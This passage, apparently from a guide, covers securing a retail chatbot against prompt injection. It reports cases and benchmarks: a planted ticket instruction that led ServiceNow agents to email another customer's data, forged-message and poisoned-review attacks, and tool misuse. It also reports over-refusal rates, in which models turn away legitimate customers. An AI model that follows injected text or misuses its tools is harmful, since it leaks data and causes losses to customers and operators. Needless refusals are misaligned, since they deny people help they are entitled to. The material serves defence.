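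Complaints are harder to protect because the model is there to read the text. If Maya fills in a complaint form, the chatbot can't learn from a code for "faulty product" whether her kettle leaks from the base or drips at the lid, and the second problem may need only an adjustment to the seal. A tight length limit would mostly hurt customers with complicated problems. Ordinary code can't add the complaint after the model has written its reply, because the reply depends on the complaint. The description field in ForcedLeak presents the same problem, since a sales agent is of little use if it can't read what a potential customer wants.

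Support tickets can be attacked in the same way. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni on ServiceNow, a platform where several AI agents can share a task. One agent might read a ticket while another looks up customer records and a third updates the system. Costello added a short instruction to a ticket, asking any AI agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it passed the request to other agents, which had the access needed to carry it out.

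ServiceNow told Costello the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and warned customers by email, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks the only real fix is for a person to approve the agents' actions, though he admits this would defeat much of the purpose of automation. At a minimum, he thinks the feature should be off until a company chooses to turn it on.

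The kettle shop could filter complaints, but bunq's experience suggests that a careful attacker can write a hostile complaint that looks ordinary. The shop should therefore assume the model will sometimes read one, and decide in advance what the model can do after that. For example, an assistant that only sorts complaints by product doesn't need access to other customers' records or the ability to issue refunds.

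## Keeping the chatbot to its subject

The kettle shop's system prompt instructs the chatbot to answer only questions about kettles, orders and deliveries. This is a scope restriction, a measure that makes a chatbot refuse requests outside the operator's subject. Of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live websites, 97% contained one. Many site owners probably didn't write the restriction themselves, since 76% of the prompts were small variations on standard templates.

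Restricting the chatbot to the shop's subject works fairly well against people who want a free programming assistant. It does little against undue refunds, redirected parcels and poisoned reviews, because these all fall within that subject.

### Three ways to restrict a chatbot

An operator can put the restriction in the system prompt, have a separate classifier check each question first, or tell the model to answer only from retrieved passages.

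The cheapest way to keep the chatbot to its subject is to put an instruction in the system prompt. The model reads the instruction along with the customer's question and generates a refusal if the question seems unrelated to kettles. But the model can misjudge what is unrelated, and a customer can make that mistake more likely. For example, a student who wants the chatbot to do his Python homework might say that the program will calculate how long a Harbour kettle takes to boil.

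Developers can train a model to follow such instructions better. For *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), researchers trained models on artificial conversations in which about one turn in nine strayed from the subject. The models recognised at least 98% of the stray questions in conversations about banking, which the training data didn't cover. Those questions were also artificial, however, and the researchers considered the hundred questions written by two human experts to be harder.

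A classifier is a second, usually much smaller model that reads the question before the chatbot does. If it labels the question off-topic, the software sends a standard refusal and the chatbot never receives the question. The classifier checks only the subject of a message, whereas an injection filter looks for hidden instructions.

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a classifier developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. It compares the customer's message with the chatbot's system prompt and calculates how likely the message is to be off-topic. GPT-4o generated the training examples, which cover many imaginary chatbots, so a shop could use the classifier before it had any customers. Each check takes about 0.03 seconds.

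This classifier is fast because it reads only the system prompt and the latest message, but it therefore lacks the rest of the conversation. If the chatbot asks Maya which neighbour should take her parcel and she replies "14", the classifier has to judge whether that number is on topic without seeing the question. It also can't detect a poisoned review, since it doesn't read the retrieved passages.

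A retrieval-only rule limits the model to answering from the passages the search returned and requires it to indicate when they don't contain the answer. The shop's knowledge base has no Python lessons, so homework questions should go unanswered. The rule should also reduce invented answers to genuine questions.

Knowing when to refuse is hard, however. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of chatbots that answer from search results, includes questions that assume something untrue. A customer might ask why the Harbour's whistle has stopped working when the Harbour has no whistle. In other cases, the passages are related to the question but don't answer it. Two reviewers might mention the age of their kettles, for example, but that isn't enough to work out how long the average Harbour lasts.

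A rule to answer only from retrieved passages is an instruction in the prompt, so the model can still break it, for example by writing Python code when a user asks. The rule may also give text written by outsiders more influence. If a retrieved review promises refunds for two years, a model that follows the rule has little basis for rejecting the claim unless another passage contradicts it.

### The argument for restriction

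The argument for restricting a chatbot to its subject as a defence against prompt injection is that attackers want something outside that subject, and they will fail because the chatbot refuses everything outside it.

The argument holds for the student with the Python homework, but not for attackers who want something the chatbot normally provides. If a customer types a fake notice from head office to get a refund on a two-year-old kettle, a classifier that checks only the subject would let his message through, because it is about a kettle. The problem with his request is the delivery date, which the classifier doesn't check. Tightening the classifier until it blocked refund requests would also stop Maya from getting her money back.

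An attacker might also ask the chatbot to send order 20817 to a new address, in the same words the real buyer would use. To tell them apart, the shop has to check who is logged in.

In the poisoned-review example, both Maya's question about her leaking Harbour and the planted advice to contact a particular repair service are on topic. A classifier that reads Maya's question will correctly find it harmless, and a rule that the model must answer only from retrieved text directs it to the hostile passage.

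Restricting the chatbot to its subject could still help if an attacker with an on-topic aim uses off-topic wording. A message that gives the chatbot a new role or hides a request in a code doesn't look like an ordinary question about kettles, so a strict system prompt might lead the model to refuse it.

### Stricter prompts against coding and tool misuse

Kaya and colleagues tested this in their simulated water-bottle shop. They compared three system prompts, two of them modelled on common prompts from live websites. The loosest told the chatbot to act as a sales agent and respond positively, and set no firm limits on unrelated tasks. It represented 36% of the prompts they extracted, so many of the 97% that mentioned scope must have done so only mildly. The hardened prompt, which represented another 33%, forbade tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role and training data. The strictest prompt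 added an explicit ban on coding.

One attack was a request for a short Python program. Another was meant to make the chatbot send a malicious link to the wrong Slack channel. The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs.

| Attack | Where the attacker put it | Loose prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | User message | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
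| Coding | Forged assistant message | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Coding | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Tool misuse | User message | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Tool misuse | Forged assistant message | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Tool misuse | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Stricter prompts reduced coding. With a forged system message, the average number of successes per model fell from 9.8 to 2.4. With an ordinary user message, it fell from 1.0 to zero, but nine of the eleven models had no successes even under the loose prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for ten of the eleven successes under that prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other.

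The choice of prompt made practically no difference to tool misuse through user messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models sent the link every time under all three prompts. The other seven models sent it only four times in 210 runs, so there was little for a stricter prompt to prevent.

This is probably because sending notifications was part of the chatbot's job. The hardened prompt forbade unrelated tasks, but the attacker asked for a notification, only through the wrong channel and with the wrong text. Asking the kettle shop's chatbot for a refund that isn't owed would be the same kind of request.

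With forged system messages, tool misuse rose from 3.0 to 6.0 as the prompts became stricter. Most of the increase came from GPT-4o, which went from no successes to ten, and GPT-4.1, which went from one to ten. GPT-4.1-mini fell from four to none. This is weak evidence that strict prompts make tools less safe, since the test covered only five models and the researchers gave no explanation, but it is enough to show that a shop shouldn't rely on strict prompts to protect a tool.

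The researchers had more success when they had a language model add rules to the tool's instructions, such as to use only the preset channel and topics and to ignore any message that tried to change them. Attack success fell by 40% to 75%. The kettle shop could similarly add a line to the refund tool's description that limits refunds to orders delivered within 30 days. The model could still fail to follow that line, so a substantial share of attacks would probably still work.

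Stricter prompts also helped only modestly when an innocent customer's question retrieved a hostile review. With the review at the end of the system prompt and no tags around it, the average number of successes fell from 4.1 under the loose prompt to 3.5 under the hardened one and 3.2 with the coding ban. Moving the review to a tool message helped more than either stricter prompt, lowering the averages to 1.3, 0.6 and 0.9 under the same three prompts.

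The maker of the most common plugin adopted stricter default prompts after Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw. The new prompts explicitly forbid coding, probably because users had complained about abuse. The default tool instructions were still easy to override when the study appeared.

### How often models refuse off-topic questions

The argument also assumes that the chatbot refuses everything outside its subject. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 imaginary chatbots, including a bank assistant, an HR helper and a medical scheduler. Each had a system prompt that listed allowed and forbidden requests, gave examples and warned against injection.

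The researchers used 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions as plain off-topic requests. They also had a Llama model disguise each question as something the particular chatbot might handle, without changing its content. To measure wrongful refusals, they gave each chatbot 50 legitimate questions. The table shows results in English for the six commercial models and two of the open models.

| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Legitimate questions wrongly refused |
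|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98.9% | 37.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6% | 92.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 78.0% | 0.1% |
| Mistral (24B) | 99.9% | 76.4% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |

Most of these models reliably refused plain exam questions, but several answered disguised ones. GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised questions, and Llama 3.3 answered nearly all. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did better on disguised questions but also turned away a large share of legitimate customers.

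Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones. In the water-bottle shop, it wrote no code for users under any of the three prompts. How often a model leaves its subject evidently depends a lot on what the customer asks for.

The test is easy in some respects. A multiple-choice exam question looks nothing like a message to a support desk, and the legitimate questions were clear-cut because the researchers replaced any that their three annotators didn't all accept. A real shop gets questions near the boundary, such as whether its descaler also works in a coffee machine, so its chatbot could wrongly refuse more often. An automated rewriter also produced the disguises. Lei and colleagues report that a further change of wording got flagship GPT and Claude models to answer a coding question, but give no details.

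They also found that one failure made others more likely. After Llama 3.3, acting as a personnel helper, had answered one disguised question, it refused 53% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%, and 3% of disguised ones, down from 69%. Gemma 3 still refused nearly all plain questions but also refused far fewer disguised ones. A customer who gets one homework answer out of the kettle chatbot may therefore find the next one easier to get.

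A simple reminder can improve these results. Lei and colleagues added a line after each question telling the model to return to its system prompt. Llama 3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions, up from 4%, and wrongly refused only 1.7% of the legitimate ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of legitimate questions with the reminder, up from 3%. Mistral already refused a third of legitimate questions in Hindi, and with the reminder it refused 81% of them. A shop that used this method without testing it on its own model and in its customers' languages could end up with a chatbot that refuses most legitimate questions.

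The models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on requests that are partly allowed and partly forbidden. For example, a customer might ask whether the Harbour kettle can heat water to 70°C and whether that is safe for a sick baby's formula. The shop might want its chatbot to answer the question about the kettle and leave the medical one to a doctor.

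The researchers invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. On the 364 requests that mixed allowed and forbidden parts, GPT-5.5 made mistakes 13% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21% and DeepSeek-V3.2 46%. When the researchers tested five of the study's nine models on one rule at a time, the error rate was 2% to 4%. A chatbot can therefore pass a test of each rule and still fail when a customer's question involves several.

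Liu and colleagues selected requests that put models under pressure, so these figures don't estimate how often real customers get bad answers. When they had a model write test requests from the company rules alone, two models erred only 4% of the time. However, the model that graded the replies missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found.

Mixed requests are common, however. For the study, people labelled 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots. Of these, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong. Liu and colleagues also put 90 test requests to the public chatbots of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the replies incorrect. Some of those 44 may have been correct under internal city rules that the researchers couldn't see.

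### What false refusals cost

A false refusal turns away a customer whose question the chatbot should have answered. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test automated graders, includes a less obvious form in which the chatbot says it lacks enough information even though the answer is in its reference material. For example, Maya might ask whether she can return her kettle, and the chatbot might reply that it can't determine this, even though the 30-day rule is in its prompt.

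Suppose the kettle shop receives 3,000 messages a month and 60 of them, or 2%, are off-topic. On artificial messages, Chua and colleagues' best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic ones (its recall), so it would catch about 59 of the shop's 60. Its precision, the share of its refusals that were correct, was also 99%, but that is misleading for the shop because half the test messages were off-topic, compared with 2% of the shop's.

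On a balanced test, those two figures imply that the classifier wrongly refused about 1% of legitimate messages. The kettle shop has 2,940 legitimate messages, so it would turn away about 29 honest customers:

$$2{,}940 \times 0.01 \approx 29$$

A third of the 88 blocked messages would come from honest customers. The classifier performs as well as it did in the test, but honest customers now far outnumber the people it is meant to stop.

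Other restrictions would block more legitimate messages. In the same test, GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions had a precision of 94% and a recall of 97%, which implies it wrongly refused about 6% of legitimate messages. At the kettle shop, that would be about 180 a month. The shop's chatbot would wrongly refuse more than 1,000 a month at GPT-4o mini's rate in OffTopicEval, but only about six at Claude Opus 4.1's, so the choice of model could matter more than whether the shop adds a classifier.

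If an average answer costs the shop a penny in computing, blocking 59 off-topic messages saves 59p. If each of the 29 honest customers emails an employee instead, and each email takes £1.50 of the employee's time, the refusals cost £43.50. A customer who gives up and shops elsewhere costs the shop more. But if somebody connects a coding tool to the chatbot and it sends 5,000 requests a day, answering them costs £50 a day, and a strict classifier could easily pay for itself.

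The customers a chatbot refuses may also be the ones who most need help. A customer might ask, "The bell is broken and number 14 has moved away, so what happens now?" This is about a delivery, but it mentions neither a kettle nor an order, and a classifier trained on tidy artificial questions could easily reject it. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real messages may differ from their artificial ones, and they tested mainly in English.

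The classifier gives each message a score, so the shop can reduce this harm by refusing only the messages with the highest scores and passing those in the middle range to an employee. It could also have the chatbot ask whether an uncertain message concerns an order. A few more homework questions would get through, but they would do the shop very little harm.

Counting refusals misses other ways that strict instructions can affect a chatbot's answers. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with and without instructions to protect a password. The longer, stricter instructions made answers to ordinary questions noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the chatbot didn't refuse. Those instructions concerned secrecy rather than subject, but a long list of forbidden topics could plausibly have a similar effect. The shop would then get more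 complaints about unhelpful answers than about refusals.

### What restriction still protects

Even though refunds and poisoned reviews are on topic, people who favour restricting the chatbot to its subject can still defend doing so. The restriction makes it harder for people to use the model for free on unrelated tasks, leaves the operator with less to test, and reduces the chance of embarrassing output.

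The evidence for hardened prompts is strongest against free use, such as getting the chatbot to write code. In the water-bottle shop, a hardened prompt stopped every coding request in a user message, and adding one costs nothing. The attack was simple, and a persistent programmer could probably write a better one. But people can get free code elsewhere, so the shop only needs to make its chatbot harder to use for coding than the alternatives.

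A password game run by Pfister and colleagues at the security firm Lakera gives some support to the claim about testing. They randomly assigned players to a general assistant, a text summariser or a chatbot limited to certain topics, as in customer support. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general assistant and 1.37 against the topic chatbot. The topic chatbot was also harder to beat with GPT-4o mini and, by a small margin, with GPT-3.5.

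The result reversed on the hardest level, where 6.4% of the players who tried it beat the topic chatbot and 2.9% beat the general assistant. This may be because players who got that far against the topic chatbot had already passed harder levels and were more skilled. The game also measures how well a chatbot keeps a password, not how well it handles a refund.

Restricting a chatbot to its subject narrows testing in practice. A shop that sells kettles can't check what its chatbot would say about every subject, but it can write a few hundred questions about kettles and inspect the answers. It would still need to test some off-topic questions, to confirm that the chatbot refuses them, and some requests that mix permitted and forbidden parts.

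Lei and colleagues go further and claim that a model unable to recognise obviously off-topic questions can't be trusted with more complicated rules. Failing such a test seems a reasonable warning sign, but a model's passing it is little evidence that it will use tools safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of the disguised questions in OffTopicEval. In the water-bottle shop, it also refused every coding request in a user message, but it sent the malicious link in all 30 runs.

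Restricting a chatbot to its subject can also prevent some embarrassing output, because most harmful requests are off-topic. Chua and colleagues paired three collections of harmful requests with the system prompts of specialised chatbots. Their two classifiers labelled between 74% and 99% of the requests off-topic, depending on the classifier and the collection. Either classifier might have stopped a shopping assistant from listing places to buy dangerous chemicals, but they could not be expected to stop a car dealer's chatbot from agreeing to sell a Tahoe for $1, because selling cars was the chatbot's subject.

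The original argument holds only in a narrower form. A well-chosen model with a firm instruction will usually refuse requests outside its subject, unless someone disguises the request well or can forge messages. The restriction does not stop people who want something within the subject. A closed list of actions would constrain them more, because it limits what the chatbot can do rather than what it can discuss.

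The remaining risk depends on what the operator has connected to the chatbot. If the kettle chatbot could only answer questions, keeping it to its subject would remove much of what a customer could gain by attacking it, though a poisoned review could still mislead Maya. With a refund tool, the most valuable thing an attacker can get from the chatbot is a refund, and refunds are on topic, so the restriction doesn't rule them out.

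## Filters that look for injected instructions

An injection filter is a separate check that tries to recognise injected instructions in text. It should catch the fake notice from head office, which an off-topic classifier would pass, because the notice is presented as a new rule from the shop. It should let through a request for a soup recipe, which is off topic but contains nothing meant to override the shop's instructions.

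### Pattern lists, classifiers and second models

A pattern list is a set of phrases that ordinary code searches for, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions. The search takes a few milliseconds and costs almost nothing to run, but it finds only wordings on the list. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a short list on 2,070 attacks and caught 3.5% of them. The list flagged no ordinary messages in that test, but it flagged 23% of a separate set of harmless messages about topics like computer security and system prompts.

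A trained classifier works like the one that detects off-topic messages, except that it has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more messages from honest customers.

The operator can also ask a second language model whether a text tries to make the chatbot do something the customer didn't request. This needs no special training and can take the customer's question into account. But the second model is slower and, like UGCBuster, has to read the hostile text, which may mislead it. Willison rejected such AI-based checks in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), where he was "very confident" that adding more AI was the wrong approach.

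### What the filter has to read

Suppose the kettle shop filters only what customers type into its chat window. Maya asks whether she can get a refund for a leaking kettle, and the filter correctly passes her question. The shop's software then adds her name, her delivery note and three retrieved passages, one of which is a stranger's review. An instruction in any of these reaches the model unchecked. Praetorian's *Bypassing LLM Supervisor Agents Through Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a penetration test that found this gap in a customer-service system.

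To close the gap, the filter must read either each untrusted part or the whole assembled prompt. Checking the parts separately produces more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and checks six parts of Maya's prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, assuming the errors are independent. Separate checks can also miss an instruction that an attacker splits between two fields, as the researcher at the second bank did with two payment references.

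A filter that runs on the assembled prompt receives both halves, but it also receives the shop's own instructions, which are the sort of text it looks for. When Shire and Kim added an opening that resembled a system prompt to harmless messages, their best classifier flagged 92% of them. Those messages already discussed security or AI, so the rate for a kettle shop would probably be lower. The shop can avoid much of the problem by giving the filter everything except the system prompt.

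Filters can also miss instructions in long passages, because many classifiers accept at most 512 tokens and the software may cut off the rest. In a 600-token passage like those in the simulated water-bottle shop, the classifier would miss an instruction near the end unless the software split the passage first.

The shop can also check each passage once, when it enters the knowledge base. If the filter flags a harmless passage, the chatbot can't use it until an employee has reviewed it, but no customer has to wait. Names, delivery notes and chat messages still need checking as they arrive.

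### Why benchmark scores mislead

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen downloadable classifiers, partly on simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 675 tasks and collected 1,533 harmless results. Liu created 584 hostile results by adding instructions to product names, which an outside seller could write on a marketplace.

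The table shows eight of the classifiers. The first three columns give the share of attacks each one caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. AgentDojo simulates assistants for office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, while BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. The last column gives each classifier's false alarms in the customer-service test at its default threshold.

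| Classifier | Customer service: caught | AgentDojo: caught | BIPIA: caught | Customer service: false alarms at default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 100% | 82.2% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| Sheltron | 95.2% | 20.1% | 57.2% | 4.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 90.8% | 73.8% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 46.2% |
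| ProtectAI v2 | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2.9% | 9.5% | 36.0% | 4.8% |

PIGuard's BIPIA score was a poor guide to how well it would protect a shop's chatbot. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not on the attacks that Liu used for the test. Their training data also contained 53 of the 62 instructions in the customer-service test, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught those 53 no more often than the nine that were not in the data (52% against 56%). Liu concludes that a classifier's success depends more on whether the text has the same form as its training examples than on whether it recognises the attack's wording.

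False alarms were more predictable, since classifiers that flagged many harmless results in one simulation tended to do so in the other. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 80% of the customer-service tasks. PIGuard gave its highest score to a routine confirmation that a password had changed. Liu also tried two general language models as judges, which caught 54% and 78% of the customer-service attacks.

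Horizon-Labs's perfect score warrants some caution. Liu set each threshold using the same harmless texts used to measure false alarms, which makes every classifier look somewhat better than it would in use. Liu also used a fixed set of attacks, and hiding them in reviews instead of product names might have favoured a different classifier.

Filters can also flag harmless messages that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim's best classifier made very few errors on ordinary test messages, but it flagged 31% of harmless prompts that touched on security, instructions or AI, taken from public collections. Raising the threshold didn't solve this, because many of these prompts scored above 0.9. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on messages in the same style as those examples, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%.

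In the simplest of Shire and Kim's classifiers, "disregard" and "instructions" were among the words that counted most heavily towards labelling a message an attack. Such a filter might raise false alarms even at a kettle shop, which gets few questions about computer security. For example, it might flag a customer who asks whether she can disregard the descaling instructions.

### Two filters for chatbots that use retrieval

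Two proposals from 2026 deal with retrieved text, either in addition to the chat or instead of it. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, combined three layers of defense and tested them on a customer-support chatbot with 500 product documents and FAQs. They ran the tests on GPT-4o and two small open models, using 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions.

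| Layers in use | What they do | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.4% | 0% |
| Layer 1 | Checks the chat message with a pattern list and a small classifier | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Layer 2 | Labels each part of the prompt by source, tells the model which sources take priority, and scans retrieved passages for known patterns | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Layer 3 | Checks the reply before the customer receives it | 38.6% | 6.7% |
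| All three | | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The three layers together added a median of 61 milliseconds, which a customer wouldn't notice. They cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while no pair of layers got it below 22.4%, so each layer seems to stop some attacks that the others miss. Eight of the 32 attacks that still succeeded used mild suggestions in retrieved text instead of commands. A review that politely recommends a repair service might also get through.

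Some of the figures are inconsistent, however. The full system blocked fewer harmless questions than layer 1 alone, which should be impossible, because a question blocked by layer 1 stays blocked whatever the later layers do. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to layer 2 keeping injections away from layer 3, but harmless questions contain no injections. The sources they describe add up to 2,240 attacks, while their table of the whole dataset lists 2,840. Their "detection rate" of 88.7% is 100% minus the attack success rate, so a chatbot with no defence would have a detection rate of 28.6%.

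Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, proposes a single layer between the search and the chatbot. A small language model reads the customer's question together with the retrieved text, writes a short explanation, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

Reading both helps because the same sentence can be harmless in one place and part of an attack in another. A leaflet might include a line telling readers to disregard the filling instructions in an earlier edition, while a reviewer might use the same words to introduce his own refund policy. Rai tested 120 pairs of texts, each with the same sentence in a harmless text and in an attack. The model judged both texts correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier and 17.5% for a pattern list.

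On the main test of 659 artificial records, Rai's model detected 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe texts. When Rai removed the customer's question and left only the retrieved text, the model still detected 98.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the safe texts.

The test was probably too easy. One language model wrote both the training and test records, and Rai dropped any whose label a second model disagreed with, which presumably removed many of the difficult ones. The pattern list caught 69% of these attacks, compared with 3.5% in Shire and Kim's test. The two lists differ, but the gap suggests that many of Rai's attacks used stock phrases.

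Rai's filter also took between 293 and 404 milliseconds per request, mostly because it writes its explanation first. Rai assumes the customer is honest, so a shop would need another check for chat messages. When Rai tried the filter on 300 passages with false facts but no instructions, it caught two, so a fake review that promises refunds for two years would almost certainly pass.

Neither filter was tested against attackers who adapted to it, so the 11.3% and the 99.4% describe only how the filters handle attacks written without them in mind. The two figures also aren't comparable, because Ahmed and colleagues measured what the chatbot did, whereas Rai measured only whether the filter raised an alarm.

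### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large retailer's chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It therefore catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms:

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \qquad\qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999$$

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

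Shire and Kim made the same calculation for two of their own classifiers. With one attack per thousand messages, ten times the rate in this example, only 7.0% of one classifier's alarms and 3.8% of the other's would be real.

If the retailer blocks every flagged message, it turns away 9,999 legitimate messages to stop 95 attacks. If an employee spends a minute checking each alarm instead, the work takes about 168 hours. The kettle shop gets 3,000 messages a month. At the same rates, it would see about 30 false alarms a month and a real attack roughly every three months, so whoever checks the alarms would soon get used to dismissing them.

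Even if a filter caught all 100 attacks, over 99% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, however, would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless results in Liu's customer-service test. This is encouraging, but a filter with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2% could also flag none by luck, and it would produce about 2,000 false alarms per million messages.

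### An attacker who keeps trying

The five attacks that the filter misses matter more if one person can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

With a filter that stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through falls to 39%, but it reaches 92% again after about 255 attempts, which software can send in an afternoon.

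However, a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. One who learns from each failure may do better than the formula suggests. He may also be able to test new wordings without sending the shop any messages, because anyone can download the classifiers in Liu's comparison. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which Liu cites on this point, covers twelve published defences, only some of which were filters, and reports that adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

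Willison has long argued that a high detection rate is the wrong goal. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he complained that vendors advertise products that catch "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. In September 2025 The Economist proposed that AI engineers should imitate the Victorians, who built with plenty of redundancy because they couldn't trust their iron. Those engineers didn't face an adversary looking for the weakest part of a bridge, and Willison (2025) replied that the approach doesn't work for security. He wrote that even "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the remaining 1%.

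The case for filters is that most attackers are less determined than the one Willison has in mind. Researchers at Unit 42, a security group at Palo Alto Networks, got an application on Amazon's Bedrock service to disclose its instructions and misuse its tools. Turning on Bedrock's built-in filter stopped those attacks. A customer who copies a trick from social media will often give up once a filter blocks it.

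A shop can also use a filter's record of flagged messages to limit repeated attempts. If the kettle shop suspends an account after three flagged messages, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt gets through before the suspension about 14% of the time, compared with 92% over 50 attempts. This works only if new accounts are hard to get, so it does little for a shop that lets anyone chat without logging in. For planted text, the record can show which review or field triggered the filter, which most of the plugins' dashboards don't show.

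How good a filter needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. A filter is probably good enough if an attacker needs fifty attempts to get a £42 refund on an old kettle. But if a single success exposes every customer's address, stopping 99% of attempts isn't enough, and the shop has to limit what the chatbot can access.

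## Checking permissions and output outside the model

The kettle shop connected its chatbot to the order system through a single account with access to everything, so the chatbot can act on any customer's order. A customer is allowed to see only his own orders and claim only his own refunds. If he gets the chatbot to look up a stranger's order, he is using the chatbot's authority instead of his own. That makes the chatbot a confused deputy, which David C considered a better comparison for prompt injection than SQL injection.

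In the standard example, a compiler had permission to write to a directory that contained the computer centre's billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the place to save some output. The compiler overwrote the records because it never checked whether the user had permission to write there.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the problem with a set *R*, which lists who may access what. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a record for which

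$$(\text{user}, \text{record}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{record}) \in R$$

An agent can have access to records that its user isn't allowed to see. In the paper's example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. If nothing checks the employee's permissions, he can get the salaries with a plain request, without tricking the assistant.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, which Beede presented at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026, describes a month of testing two assistants that employees used through Slack. The assistants acted with the broad permissions of their own service accounts rather than the permissions of the person asking.

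The formula fits a poisoned review less well, because the user in that case is Maya, who is allowed to see her own order. The reviewer has no permission, but he isn't in the conversation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one of the emails contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had only authorised it to read. The payment software receives valid credentials and pays, because it checks which program is calling and has no information about what the user authorised.

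### What ordinary code should decide

Ordinary code should decide which records the chatbot may read and which actions may run, based on the logged-in customer's identity and regardless of the model's output. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker fully controls that output, then examines whether the permissions still limit the damage.

A shop that limits its chatbot to three tools still needs to check each call the chatbot makes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes between choosing which tools a model can call and checking whether a particular call is allowed, given its values and the customer. If the refund software accepts any well-formed amount and destination from the model, the shop is relying on the model for that check.

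The order lookup needs only one extra condition:

`select * from orders where number = ? and customer = ?`

The model supplies the order number, but the shop's software takes the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't change. If another customer gets the model to request Maya's order, number 20817, the database returns nothing. Because the model never receives Maya's record, no injection can make it reveal the contents.

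The permission check has to happen before the lookup returns any data. After that, it is too late to tell the model not to reveal other people's orders, because it might not follow the instruction, and the data can leak even if it does. Kaya and colleagues found that the most common plugin sent the raw results of tool calls to the visitor's browser. With such a plugin, a chatbot could look up Maya's order, refuse to discuss it, and still have disclosed it to anyone who inspected the traffic.

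### Refunds and address changes at the kettle shop

The table shows what happens when the model requests various actions, first if the software carries out every well-formed request and then if it checks each one.

| What the model requests | Without checks | With checks |
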